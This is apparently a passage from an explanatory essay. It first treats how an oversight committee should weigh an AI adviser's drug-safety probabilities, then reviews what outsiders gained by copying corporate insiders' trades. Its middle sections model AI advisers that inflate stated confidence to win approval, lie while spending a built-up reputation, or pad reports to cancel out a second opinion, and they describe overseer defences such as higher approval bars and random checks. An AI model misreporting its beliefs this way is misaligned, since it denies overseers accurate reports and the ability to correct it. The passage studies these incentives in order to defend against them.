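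A better score on one measure isn't enough to justify adopting the expert's probability. In another of their examples, applied here to the drug, the overseer starts at 40%. Half the time the expert says 90%, and the drug is harmful in 80% of those cases. The other half of the time the expert says 40%, and the drug is safe. The expert has a better expected Brier score than the overseer (0.165 against 0.24, where lower is better), but when the expert says 90%, the overseer should move only to 80%. If the break-even probability for withdrawing the drug were 85%, the expert would withdraw it and the overseer would be right to object. An AI that scores better than its overseer on a published benchmark may therefore still be the wrong one to decide, if the stakes put the break-even probability in a range where the AI is overconfident.

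An overseer can't totally trust an adviser just by deciding to. The probabilities the committee might hold after the report must average out to the one it started with. So if it starts at 1% and totally trusts the AI, it must expect the AI to report 99% or more in at most about 1% of cases. When the committee was 90% sure that the AI was reliable, it expected alarms in 59 of 1,000 cases. If each of those alarms came with a figure of 99%, the committee did not totally trust the AI, and it was right to raise its probability only to 16%.

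The overseer's own probability must also lie within the range of probabilities it thinks the expert might have. If a committee assigns a probability of 1% but is sure that the AI will give at least 20%, either it doesn't trust the AI or it should already have moved to at least 20%. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which applies the theory to delegating decisions to an AI, observes that total trust rarely holds in practice.

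### Trust limited to one subject

Most experts deserve trust only on some questions. Someone might trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about share prices. *Local Trust*, a post that explains the theory, shows that when trust is limited in this way, an overseer can have total trust without reflection even if the expert has no self-doubt.

Its example is a forecaster, Alice, who always gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Her record over 60 days might look like this.

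| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

It rains on 40% of all days. When Alice says exactly 75%, it rains 70% of the time, so someone who knows her record should move to 70%, not 75%. But it rains on 18 of the 24 days when she says at least 75%. That is exactly 75%, so total trust holds.

Suppose a bet wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't. The break-even probability is 0.72, so someone with no forecast would refuse the bet every day and end with 0. Alice would accept it on 24 days, winning 18 times and losing 6 times, for a total gain of 72. Someone who heard her forecasts and corrected them would bet only on the four days when she was certain, and gain 112. The listener can do better than Alice because she is an expert on rain but not on her own calibration. If reflection held, the listener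 could not improve on her forecasts by correcting them.

Local trust justifies delegating a decision only when its payoffs depend solely on the expert's subject. The committee might trust the AI completely about whether the drug causes heart attacks. But whether to withdraw it also depends on what patients would take instead and how much risk is acceptable for the relief the drug gives, and the AI may have no special competence in either. The theory is also incomplete. Dorst and colleagues proved the link between trust and accuracy for a single quantity. For decisions limited to one subject, they proved that a preference for delegating implies trust, but only conjectured that trust implies a preference for delegating.

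### The assumption of shared goals

All of this assumes that an expert making the decision would use its own probabilities and the overseer's values. An AI making the decision may also bring in its own values.

Suppose the AI's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and are equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. The committee starts at 50% and would withdraw the drug only at 80% or higher. The AI gives more weight to removing harmful drugs and would withdraw at 20% or higher. If the AI reports its probability and the committee decides, the committee withdraws the drug only at 90% and can expect to gain about 0.17. If the AI decides, it is just as accurate but also withdraws the drug at 50%, so the committee can expect to lose 0.33. The committee would have done better without the AI, because it would have kept the drug and got 0.

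*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves more general results of this kind. The value of delegating falls or stays the same as the two parties disagree about what to do in a wider range of cases. An overseer who keeps the decision never does worse with a better-informed adviser.

The committee can still be misled even if it keeps the decision. Total trust concerns the expert's actual probability, but the committee hears only the probability the AI reports. An AI that wants the drug withdrawn could believe the probability of harm is 50% and report 99%. The theory doesn't cover how to infer the actual probability from the reported one. That inference depends on what the adviser gains from being believed.

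### When to go beyond the adviser

An overseer with evidence of its own should sometimes end up more confident than the adviser. Suppose the committee and the AI both start at a 50% probability of harm. The committee reads reports from doctors and moves to 70%, while the AI studies separate patient records and moves to 80%. Each has found evidence of harm that the other hasn't seen, so the committee should end up above 80%, rather than at the 75% average.

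Easwaran and colleagues defend a rule that multiplies the odds. The committee's odds are 7 to 3 and the AI's are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 28 to 3, a probability of about 90%. They take a similar case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident of a drug dosage, and an equally qualified colleague who worked it out independently is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence, but multiplying the odds raises it above 99.8%, which makes sense because two careful doctors are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

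The rule matches Bayes' rule only under certain assumptions about how the adviser's probability varies with the truth. It also counts shared evidence twice. To correct for this, the overseer divides by the odds that the shared evidence alone would support:

combined odds = own odds × adviser's odds ÷ odds on the shared evidence

If the committee and the AI had both read a report that took them from 50% to 60%, and separate evidence had then taken the committee to 70% and the AI to 80%, the combined probability would be 86% instead of 90%. If the AI had seen all the evidence that took the committee to 70%, the combined probability would be 80%, so the committee should adopt the AI's probability. Reflection is therefore right when the adviser has all the overseer's evidence and handles it correctly.

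The starting probability matters a great deal when the harm is rare. Suppose the committee and the AI both start at a 1% probability that the drug is harmful, and independent evidence takes the committee to 5% and the AI to 20%. Although each still thinks the drug is probably safe, the combined probability of harm is 57%, because the committee's evidence raised the odds about fivefold and the AI's raised them about 25-fold. A committee that treated 50% as neutral would take the AI's 20% as evidence of safety and lower its own probability from 5% to about 1%.

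*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) reports that the philosopher Franz Dietrich showed that, for opinions about objective chances, the multiplying rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. This helps an overseer who can't inspect the evidence, but the overseer still has to know how much of it is new, and can't learn that from an AI's probability.

Overlap can also arise after the advisers have finished their work. If two advisers at 60% consult each other before reporting, each will give about 69%. An overseer at 80% who treats those reports as independent will reach 95%, when the original opinions justified only 90%. AIs that have read one another's published analyses could cause the same error.

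Sometimes agreement justifies only a small increase in probability. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a coin that is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time. If two people with separate evidence each give heads 60%, multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is too high for either kind of coin. They should instead multiply their odds that the coin is biased. Each is 60% sure that it is, so their agreement raises that probability to 69% and the probability of heads to only about 62%.

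### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, argue that an authority's judgment should replace the listener's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for extending this view to AI, called AI preemptionism, and then rejects it. AI preemptionism applies only to systems that users rightly recognise as better placed than themselves to judge a particular subject. Such a system needn't have beliefs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Rico Hauswald's argument that an AI can function as an authority because its users face the same gap in knowledge, and the same difficulty following the reasoning, as they do with human authorities.

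The main argument for preemption rests on the adviser's record. Suppose the AI would judge 950 of 1,000 drugs correctly and the committee, working alone, would judge 700 correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 320 drugs, and the AI is right about 285 of those. If the committee overruled the AI in a random half of the disagreements, it would judge only 825 drugs correctly, compared with 950 if it set its own opinion aside and always followed the AI.

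On the opposing, total-evidence view, the user treats the AI's output as a strong reason for belief and adds it to the reasons they already have. If the committee knew something important that the AI didn't in 40 of the cases, and was right in 30 of those while the AI was right in the other 10, it could raise the total to 970 by overruling the AI in only those 40. But committees may be bad at recognising such cases. If this one overruled the AI 150 times, and was right in 30 of those cases while the AI would have been right in the other 120, the total would fall to 860. Which policy is more accurate depends on how well the overseer can tell when its own reasons add something.

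Lange doubts that preemption would be safe even with a very accurate AI, because users may assume that the AI has already considered everything they know, and specialists who always defer may lose the skill they need to notice when it fails. Lange also argues that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. This is less true of current language models, which often express doubt, though that doubt may be poorly calibrated. The worry about lost skill is a good reason to keep people practising, but it doesn't affect what the committee should believe about this drug today.

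In Lange's own version of the total-evidence view, the user defers by default but withholds or revisits that deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the subject on which testers validated the AI.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

When none of these conditions holds, the user defers, so in ordinary cases the rule gives the same result as preemption. It also doesn't specify how much to update when, for instance, another AI disagrees. The committee still needs likelihood ratios or a rule for combining probabilities to decide that.

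If the drug committee treated the AI as an authority and replaced its own judgment with the AI's, it would raise its probability to 99% and withdraw the drug, whether it had started at 1% or 20%. That would be correct if the AI were well calibrated on alarms of this kind and had already taken account of the years of uneventful use. Lowering the figure because of those years would then count them twice. But this committee has no evidence of such calibration. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify as authorities, since they would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice trouble. Narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical testing come closest. Without a comparable record for its own adviser, the committee has no grounds on either view for adopting 99%, and has to work from its uncertainty about the AI's reliability,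 as before.

The two views would lead to different decisions if the AI did have such a record. Suppose the committee discovered that one hospital had counted deaths among patients who were prescribed the drug but never took it. A committee that followed preemption strictly would ignore this and stay at 99%. On Lange's view, the discovery is a reason to stop and ask the AI for a new assessment. If the AI leaves that hospital out and still reports 99%, the objection has been answered and the committee should defer. If the figure drops to 60%, the drug should stay on the market, because withdrawing it requires 80%.

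## What if the adviser wants to be believed?

An AI that gains something when the committee withdraws the drug has a reason to overstate the probability of harm. Economists have studied self-interested advisers since the early 1980s. In their models, an adviser wants an outcome if it chooses the reports most likely to bring that outcome about, so "wants" can apply to an AI that has no feelings. The overseer knows that the adviser behaves this way and has to decide how much to update on its report.

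### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the adviser can send it without expense or penalty, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) developed the standard model, in which an adviser whose goals differ from the overseer's reveals, in effect, only a range in which the truth lies. The report can convey more when their goals are closer.

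Suppose the committee can take any share of patients off the drug. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and only the AI knows it. The committee wants to take off exactly that share, while the AI wants to take off 10 percentage points more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the share taken off and the share it wants. If the committee believed precise figures, the AI would report 10 points more than the right share. If the committee then subtracted 10 points, the AI would report 20 more, and so on.

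A vaguer report can still be credible. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) explains that the ranges must leave an adviser exactly on a boundary indifferent between the reports on either side. Here the boundary is at 30%, and the committee takes off 15% of patients if the AI reports "below 30%" and 65% if it reports "above 30%". An AI that knows the right share is exactly 30% would like 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. If the AI wanted only 2 points more than the committee, it could credibly distinguish five ranges, with boundaries at 4%, 16%, 36% and 64%. If it wanted 25 points more, its report would convey no information. Even when goals are close, the committee might ignore the AI, which would then have no reason to make its reports informative.

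An adviser can credibly say less when the only choice is between withdrawing the drug and keeping it. In an earlier example, the AI's probability of harm was equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. The AI wanted the drug withdrawn at 20% or higher, while the committee required 80%, and an honest report was worth about 0.17 to the committee. But an AI that can say anything will send the same message at 50% as at 90%, because it wants the drug withdrawn in both cases. The committee can infer only an average of 70%, so it keeps the drug and the advice is worthless. The AI loses too, because the committee keeps the drug even at 90%, when both would want it withdrawn.

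If an adviser wants the same action whatever the facts are, its advice on whether to take that action isn't credible, but its advice on which of two options to choose may be. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller profits equally from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, the committee might believe an alarmist AI about which of two drugs is more dangerous. The AI loses this credibility if it has even a slight preference between the two.

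### Building a reputation and spending it

Suppose the committee is 90% sure that its AI is honest and perfectly reliable, and thinks that a dishonest AI would raise the alarm about every drug. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is only 10, as before, so even the committee that started at 20% should keep the drug.

If the committee will consult the AI again, a dishonest AI has a reason to tell the truth for now. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser whose motives the other party doesn't know. The adviser becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it gains by using that credibility to deceive. Lying is most tempting when the adviser would gain a lot from it or has little future influence to lose. An AI that has been right about twenty minor drugs may therefore still lie about a major one.

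In this kind of model, if honest advisers never made mistakes, a single false report would expose a dishonest adviser. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's theory to advisers with imperfect information, such as company insiders and financial commentators. An insider who knows that good news is coming can sell shares, announce bad news, and buy the shares back cheaply before the good news comes out. Because an honest insider is sometimes wrong, the public can't tell a lie from a mistake. Dishonest insiders can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

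Suppose an honest AI is right about 90% of drugs. A dishonest one has equally good information, but one time in five it reports the opposite of what it believes, so it is right 74% of the time. The committee starts out 90% sure that the AI is honest, then learns that one of its reports was false. An honest AI would make such an error 10% of the time and a dishonest one 26% of the time, so the committee's trust falls only to 78%. Five correct reports in a row would bring it back above 90%.

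But if the dishonest AI kept lying at the same rate and the committee learned the outcome every time, a typical run of 50 reports would reduce trust to about 5%. To avoid this, the AI would have to lie less often, or mostly when nobody could check. The committee also needs some idea of how often a dishonest AI would lie, because that determines how much each error counts against the AI.

Concern for reputation can make honest advisers less informative too. Morris (1997) gives the example of an investment adviser who hears good things about a crazy-sounding scheme and keeps quiet so that clients will take later advice seriously. Suppose an honest AI warns about 90% of harmful drugs and 5% of safe ones, and an alarmist AI warns about all harmful drugs and 40% of safe ones. A warning multiplies the odds that the AI is honest by 0.9 if the drug proves harmful and by 0.125 if it proves safe, so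 the AI loses some trust either way. In Morris's model, an honest adviser can still tell the truth when the current decision is important enough, but no adviser conveys anything when it is unimportant enough. If an AI is trying to preserve its influence, the committee should therefore treat its silence about minor dangers as weak evidence that there are none.

An adviser's stated confidence may be less credible than the direction of its advice. *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders* (Klumpp, 2006) extends Benabou and Laroque's model from one informed trader to many. When there are enough traders, no single report moves the price much, and the price ends up close to the truth. A trader with good news therefore does best to buy and to say truthfully that the news is good. But each trader would also like to overstate how certain the news is, so nobody believes their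 claims about certainty. This result depends on traders profiting from the price, so it doesn't transfer directly to a committee consulting several AIs. But in both cases an adviser has more reason to exaggerate its confidence than to reverse its advice.

### Rewarding accuracy and approving on confidence

So far, the adviser has risked at most its reputation by lying. An overseer that later learns the truth can also penalise inaccurate reports. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that is rewarded for accuracy and also gains if its report wins approval for the action it proposes. They have in mind AI systems whose training rewards both accuracy and approval.

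Suppose the AI's penalty is its Brier score, the squared error of its stated probability. If the AI believes that the probability of harm is p and reports r, its expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The AI's report affects only the last term, so the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference between the report and the belief. If the AI cared only about accuracy, it would report p.

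Now suppose that winning approval is worth as much to the AI as avoiding a penalty of 0.01. The committee's break-even probability is 0.8, so it might decide to withdraw the drug whenever the AI reports at least 0.8. An AI that believes 0.75 can win approval by reporting 0.8, which adds only 0.0025 to its expected penalty. Any AI with a belief above 0.7 will report at least 0.8, and the committee will withdraw drugs that it should keep.

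The committee can prevent this by raising the approval threshold to 0.9. An AI whose belief is 0.8 would then lose exactly 0.01 by reporting 0.9, which is what approval is worth to it. An AI with a lower belief would lose more than that, so it does better to report honestly.

| AI's belief | Report if the bar is 0.8 | Decision | Report if the bar is 0.9 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | keep | 0.65 | keep |
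| 0.75 | 0.80 | withdraw (mistake) | 0.75 | keep |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | withdraw | 0.90 | withdraw |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | withdraw | 0.95 | withdraw |

Lovén and Tarkoma call this higher bar the reserve report. With the Brier score, it equals the break-even probability plus the square root of the prize, where the prize is the value of approval in accuracy units. With this bar, the committee makes the same decisions as if it could see the AI's beliefs, and it doesn't need to know how common harmful drugs are. It doesn't need a sharp cut-off either. The decisions would be the same if the chance of approval rose steadily from zero at a report of 0.85 to certainty at 0.9.

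The committee can't avoid the overstatement by choosing a more gradual rule. Suppose it withdrew each drug with a probability equal to the chance of harm the AI reported. Every AI would overstate by the same half a percentage point, which would be easy to correct, but the committee would withdraw about half of the drugs with a 50% chance of harm when it should withdraw none of them. To make the best decisions, it has to withdraw every drug with a chance of harm above 80% and none below, which gives an AI whose estimate is just under 80% a reason to exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that in their set-up only a rule that ignores the report keeps every report truthful.

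The reserve report corrects the committee's decision but doesn't make the reports accurate. An AI with any belief from 0.8 to 0.9 will report 0.9. This is harmless if the committee uses the report only for its decision and then discards it. But a doctor who saw the figure in the patient notes might take 90% literally when the AI's actual belief was 80%. Averaging the figures from several AIs wouldn't help, because they would all err in the same direction.

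The committee also has to know how much the AI values approval. If the prize were 0.0225, the AI would overstate by up to 0.15 to win approval, and a bar of 0.9 would let through any belief above 0.75. If the prize were 0.0025, the same bar would reject good cases where the AI's belief is between 0.8 and 0.85.

If the prize for approval is above 0.04, no bar can keep out every AI with a belief below 0.8. An AI that believes 0.8 loses only (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, by claiming to be certain, so with a larger prize, some AIs with lower beliefs will clear even the highest possible bar. For example, if the bar is 100% and the prize is 0.09, any AI with a belief above 0.7 will claim 100%.

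The committee can then separate good cases from bad only by making approval uncertain. If it accepts claims of 100% with probability 4/9, the expected prize falls from 0.09 to 0.04, and only AIs with beliefs of at least 0.8 will claim 100%. But the committee will also turn down more than half of the good cases. It could instead use the logarithmic score, which has no such limit because the penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong is infinite, but anything like that penalty would be hard to impose in practice.

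### When nobody learns the outcome

The committee can't score a report without learning whether the drug was harmful. Suppose it finds out in only half of cases, and the AI can't tell which ones. The expected penalty for overstating halves, so a prize of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.02 would if the committee always found out, and the bar has to rise to 0.94. If the committee finds out in fewer than a quarter of cases, the same prize has the effect of one above 0.04, and no bar is high enough.

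The drug committee is in a worse position, because if it withdraws the drug, it may never find out whether the AI was right. An AI that claims 100% confidence would then get its recommendation accepted and avoid the penalty, so requiring a higher stated confidence is useless. The models of reputation don't help either, since they also depend on the overseer eventually learning the truth.

One remedy is to keep some drugs in use at random, whatever the AI reports. Lovén and Tarkoma cite earlier work on forecasts that determine decisions, which found that truthful reporting requires giving every option some chance of being chosen. The committee would then sometimes have to leave patients on a drug that the AI rates as almost certainly harmful. A small trial that the committee can stop early would be easier to defend, though it might give a less definite answer.

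The committee could instead score the AI against the later opinion of an expert panel. But if the panel can't verify the analysis either, the AI's reward depends on convincing the panel, which may well strengthen the incentive the committee was trying to remove. Without any way to score accuracy, the AI's report is cheap talk again. How much the committee can learn from it depends on how far the AI's goals differ from the committee's and how likely the AI is to be honest anyway.

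### Would a trained AI model behave this way?

Lovén and Tarkoma's agent knows the approval rule and always sends the report that gives it the highest expected payoff. A trained AI model doesn't necessarily do this. Training makes behaviour that earned rewards more likely, but the model may not weigh rewards when it answers a new question. It might report honestly out of habit, or exaggerate by the same amount however high the approval threshold is.

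If the AI is honest, a bar of 0.9 wrongly rejects good cases between 0.8 and 0.9. If the AI is strategic and the prize is 0.01, a bar of 0.8 does as much harm by letting through bad cases between 0.7 and 0.8. If all beliefs in this range are equally common and the committee thinks the AI is as likely to be honest as strategic, the committee should set the bar at 0.85, which halves the expected loss compared with either extreme. In general, the best bar is 0.8 plus a tenth of the probability that the AI is strategic.

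The AI may also be wrong about its own reliability. The reserve report sorts cases by what the AI believes, so an AI that sincerely gives a 90% probability to claims that are true 60% of the time will still meet the threshold. The committee would have to correct for that separately, using a record of how often such claims turned out to be true.

Lovén and Tarkoma mention other limits of their model. It assumes that the overseer knows how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, which depends on the agent's training, and that the two interact only once. Over repeated interactions, the overseer might be able to detect exaggeration and withdraw the agent's permission to act. Detecting an overstatement of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 observed outcomes, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about four times as many. The model also covers only a single yes-or-no outcome, while a real recommendation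 may involve many claims.

### When the client may ask a second AI

A committee that suspects its adviser might ask another AI for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that anticipates this from its client. The adviser wants the client's final estimate to reach a target. It can predict the second AI's advice, but it may not know whether the client will ask for it. The client takes a weighted average of its initial estimate and whatever advice it receives.

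Suppose the drug causes 40 deaths a year. The committee initially estimates 20, and the adviser wants it to conclude 100. The committee averages its initial estimate with every figure it receives. If it never asks for a second opinion, the adviser reports 180, and the average of 20 and 180 is 100. If the committee then unexpectedly consulted a second AI that truthfully reported 40, its estimate would fall to 80. But an adviser that knew the committee would always consult the second AI would report 240, which would bring the average of 20, 240 and 40 back to 100 and cancel the effect of the accurate second opinion.

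If there is an even chance that the committee will ask, the adviser has to compromise and reports about 198. The committee's final estimate is then about 109 if it doesn't ask and 86 if it does. The adviser misses its target either way, but the average estimate is still about 98, so the committee is hardly any closer to the truth. Making the second AI unpredictable has a similar effect. If it were equally likely to report 10 or 70, and the committee always asked, the final estimate would be 90 or 110, which keeps the adviser's bias and adds random error.

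These results depend on the committee taking every figure at face value. Liu and Sinchaisri's client never tries to work out the adviser's motives. A committee that saw 240 next to 40 should suspect at least one of its sources, and could give less weight to an adviser whose figures were often extreme. An adviser that gives probabilities can't go above 100%, which limits how far it can offset another opinion. The second AI in this model never answers the first adviser's arguments, though it would in a debate between models.

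An adviser that anticipates a second opinion can also help the client, if it is trying to lead the client to the truth and the second AI is wrong. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this with 69 participants in an online forecasting game, using recommendations written in advance. When participants saw advice from two AIs, their final forecasts gave a weight of about 0.35 to their own initial forecast, 0.37 to the main adviser and 0.28 to the second AI. In some rounds, the main adviser's figure was as far from the correct answer as the second AI's but on the opposite side, so that their errors would cancel. The average error was 24.9 in those rounds and 30.3 when the adviser made no such adjustment. The difference was too uncertain to show that the adjustment helped (the 95% interval ran from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse).

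The experiment also suggests that an adviser may be able to predict who will seek a second opinion. To see the second AI's advice, participants had to type a code within a time limit. They succeeded in about half of the rounds with a four-character code and a quarter of those with a ten-character code. In the two four-character rounds, 28 people never got the advice, 29 got it both times and only 12 got it once. If everyone had been equally likely to succeed in each round, about 34 people would have got it once. An adviser that learned a client's habits would therefore often know whether to allow for a second opinion.

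An overseer can use two advisers more effectively if it can punish them for disagreeing. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which the overseer acts on their reports when they match and otherwise does something both advisers dislike. If each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying. For example, if two AIs want the drug restricted, the committee could announce that it will leave the drug on the market whenever their reports differ. But the committee would have to be willing to do that even when one of them might be right. The scheme also fails if the AIs settle on the same false report, which two copies of one model might do without communicating.

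## What did outsiders gain by following corporate insiders' filings?

Executives and directors of American companies can legally trade their own company's shares, as long as they don't act on important information that the public lacks. They make tens of thousands of these trades a year, so economists have plenty of evidence on what outsiders gained by copying them.

### What a filing reveals

Legally, a company's insiders are its officers, its directors and anyone who owns more than 10% of its shares. They must usually file Form 4 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, within two business days of a trade, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*. The form shows who traded, when, how many shares and at what price. It also has a code for the type of transaction, such as P for a purchase, S for a sale and G for a gift.

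Insiders don't have to give a reason for a trade on the form. An executive may sell to buy a house, or to avoid keeping all their savings in one company. There are fewer reasons to buy, but even a purchase may not reflect a fresh judgment about the company. Zhao (2026), in *Insider Purchases Far Below the 52-Week High*, checked 50 filings from 2024 with code P, which marks a purchase. Only two stated that the insider had bought on the open market, and 27 didn't indicate where the purchase took place. Two others reported purchases in share offerings that the company had arranged to raise money.

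An outsider who copies an insider's trade can earn much less than the insider does. Suppose a finance director buys shares at $10.00 on Monday and files the form on Wednesday evening. The shares open at $10.40 on Thursday, and six months later they trade at $10.60. If the market has not moved, the director has earned 6%, while an outsider who bought at Thursday's open has earned 1.9% before trading costs. The return from the trade date is evidence of how much the insider knew, but researchers have to measure from the disclosure date to find out what outsiders could gain by following.

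### What insiders earned

*Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of returns measured from the trade date. It uses more than 550,000 trades by officers and directors between 1975 and 1996 to model a fund that bought every share insiders bought, at that day's closing price, and held it for six months. The holding period is six months because insiders who buy and sell within that time must hand any profit to the company. The fund earned an abnormal return of 0.52% to 0.68% a month, depending on the risk adjustment, or more than 6% a year. A similar fund of the shares insiders sold had no significant abnormal return.

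About a quarter of insiders' gain on purchases came within the first five trading days, and half within the first month. Jeng and colleagues say that most trades took more than 21 trading days to become public, so a typical follower would have missed that half. Over the next five months, the shares earned another 0.29% to 0.48% a month, or about 1.5% to 2.4% in total. If buying and later selling cost 1%, the figure Jeng and colleagues use in a similar calculation, the follower would have kept 0.5% to 1.4%.

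Disclosure may have been quicker than that. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2010) reports a median delay of three days for trades between 1986 and 2007. Until 2002, the law let insiders file as late as the tenth day of the following month, but these figures suggest that most filed sooner.

### What followers could earn

Lakonishok and Lee (2001), in *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, studied more than a million insider trades from 1975 to 1995. Over the five days from the report of a trade, shares that managers had bought beat the market by only 0.13%, and shares they had sold lagged it by 0.23%. Either the trades contained little information or investors were slow to use it.

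Investors seem to have been slow to respond to insiders' filings in smaller companies. Lakonishok and Lee ranked companies by their managers' publicly reported purchases and sales over six months. The companies with the most buying beat those with the most selling by 4.8% over the next year, after adjustment for company size and for how cheap the shares were relative to the company's accounts. Nearly all the useful information came from purchases in smaller companies. When at least three insiders traded in a small company and nearly all of them bought, for large sums, the shares returned about 7 percentage points more over the year. In large companies, the difference after the same pattern of trading was 1.3 points, which could easily have been chance.

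Jeng and colleagues, by contrast, found that insiders' purchases in small companies did not earn significantly more than those in large ones. Both results can be true if large companies' share prices adjust before a follower can act, so that only the insider gains. The studies also weighted trades differently, which may explain some of the difference.

Shares in small companies are expensive to trade, so it isn't clear that followers could keep these gains. Lakonishok and Lee cite Seyhun (1986) and Rozeff and Zaman (1988), who found that outsiders who imitated insiders made nothing after trading costs. They also cite Bettis, Vickrey and Vickrey (1997), who found that outsiders could profit after costs by studying top executives' large trades. The results may differ partly because the studies looked at different trades.

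From January 1985 to July 1997, one newsletter based its share recommendations solely on insiders' trades. Its picks returned 16.0% a year after costs, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 18.4%. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $64,000 with the newsletter and $83,000 with the index. The comparison covers only one newsletter and doesn't adjust for risk.

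### Separating routine trades from the rest

If most insider trades have nothing to do with private information, a follower who copies all of them dilutes the useful ones. Cohen and colleagues tried to filter out the useless ones using only public records. They called an insider routine if they had traded in the same calendar month for at least three years in a row, and opportunistic otherwise. An executive who buys shares every March after a February bonus is routine, and so is a founder who sells shares every November to diversify.

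How much outsiders can learn from an insider's purchase depends on its likelihood ratio. An executive who buys every March would buy this March whether the company was doing well or badly, so the purchase has a ratio close to 1. Suppose another executive buys in 2% of months when there is nothing special to know and in 10% of months when good news is on the way. That executive's purchases have a ratio of 5.

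The researchers classified each insider at the start of a year, using only earlier trades, and then followed what the insider did next, so an outsider could have applied the rule at the time. Testing the rule on later trades matters because anyone who searches past returns for a rule that separates good trades from bad will find one, even if it works only by chance. Windows of one, two, four and five years gave similar results. The rule needs a trading history, so it covered only about a third of all insider trades.

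At one company in the data, disguised under the name Moonburst, one insider sold shares every month for two and a half years, while the chief financial officer sold only occasionally. The share price rose by an average of 2.5% a month, so an outsider who bet against the shares whenever any insider sold would have lost an average of 2.5% a month. Betting against them only in the months when the financial officer sold would have made an average of 10.9% in each of those months.

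Routine traders made 55% of the trades in the full sample and 64% of the purchases. To test the sorting, Cohen and colleagues formed one portfolio for opportunistic traders and one for routine traders each month, buying the shares each group had just bought and betting against those it had just sold. The monthly abnormal returns were as follows.

| How the portfolio weights companies | Opportunistic trades | Routine trades |
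|---|---|---|
| By market value | 0.82% | −0.20% |
| Equally | 1.80% | 0.43% |

The 0.82% estimate is the more cautious one because it doesn't depend mainly on small companies. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.6%. Neither of the routine figures is clearly different from zero. When insiders made unusually many opportunistic trades, their company also had about 20% more announcements, news stories and analysts' reports in the following month. Routine trades predicted no such increase.

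These returns come from the month after the trade, so they are close to what a follower could have earned. Cohen and colleagues repeated their main regressions with returns that started on the eleventh of the month, after the old legal filing deadline, and the results hardly changed. But the figures exclude trading costs. A follower who replaced the whole portfolio every month, at a cost of 1% each time, would have spent more than the 0.82% return. Trading less often would have helped, because the gains kept growing for about six months and did not reverse.

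### The dispute about sales

Earlier studies had found little or no information in insiders' sales, but Cohen and colleagues reported that sales accounted for more than half of the improvement from sorting insiders into routine and opportunistic traders. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Wintoki (2015), in *Insider Trading Patterns*, object that the contribution from sales came largely from the routine group. In the portfolio tests, shares that routine traders sold went on to do unusually well, which widened the gap between the groups without showing that opportunistic sales came before losses. An outsider who took an opportunistic sale as a warning could therefore have been wrong.

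Biggerstaff and colleagues think sales do contain information but that earlier researchers measured it at the wrong time. An insider who expects bad news in the distant future can sell gradually over several months, and will stop when the news is about to come out. They separated isolated trades from sequences, in which an insider trades in the same direction in more than one month with gaps of no more than a month. Between 1986 and 2012, abnormal returns averaged about +0.7% a month during a sequence of sales, then −1.2% to −1.4% in the month after it ended. They were −0.6% to −0.7% in the month after an isolated sale.

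Suppose an insider sells in January, February and March. On these figures, the shares would gain 0.7% in both February and March, then lose about 1.3% in April. A researcher who averaged the three months after each sale would get almost zero and conclude that the insider knew nothing.

That is good evidence that insiders know something when they sell, but an outsider could not have used it in the same way. In April, nobody outside the company knows whether the March sale was the last. Because the definition allows a one-month gap, an outsider would have to wait until the end of May to be sure, and by then the April fall is over. An isolated sale has the same problem, since it looks like the first sale of a sequence. Cohen and colleagues' rule doesn't depend on later trades.

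When Biggerstaff and colleagues separated isolated trades from sequences, they found that the purchases and sales of traders whom Cohen and colleagues had called routine also predicted sizeable abnormal returns. Cohen and colleagues showed that an outsider who treated every month's trades alike would have gained nothing from the routine ones, but it is probably too strong to say that more than half of insider trades carry no information.

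### The first day after disclosure

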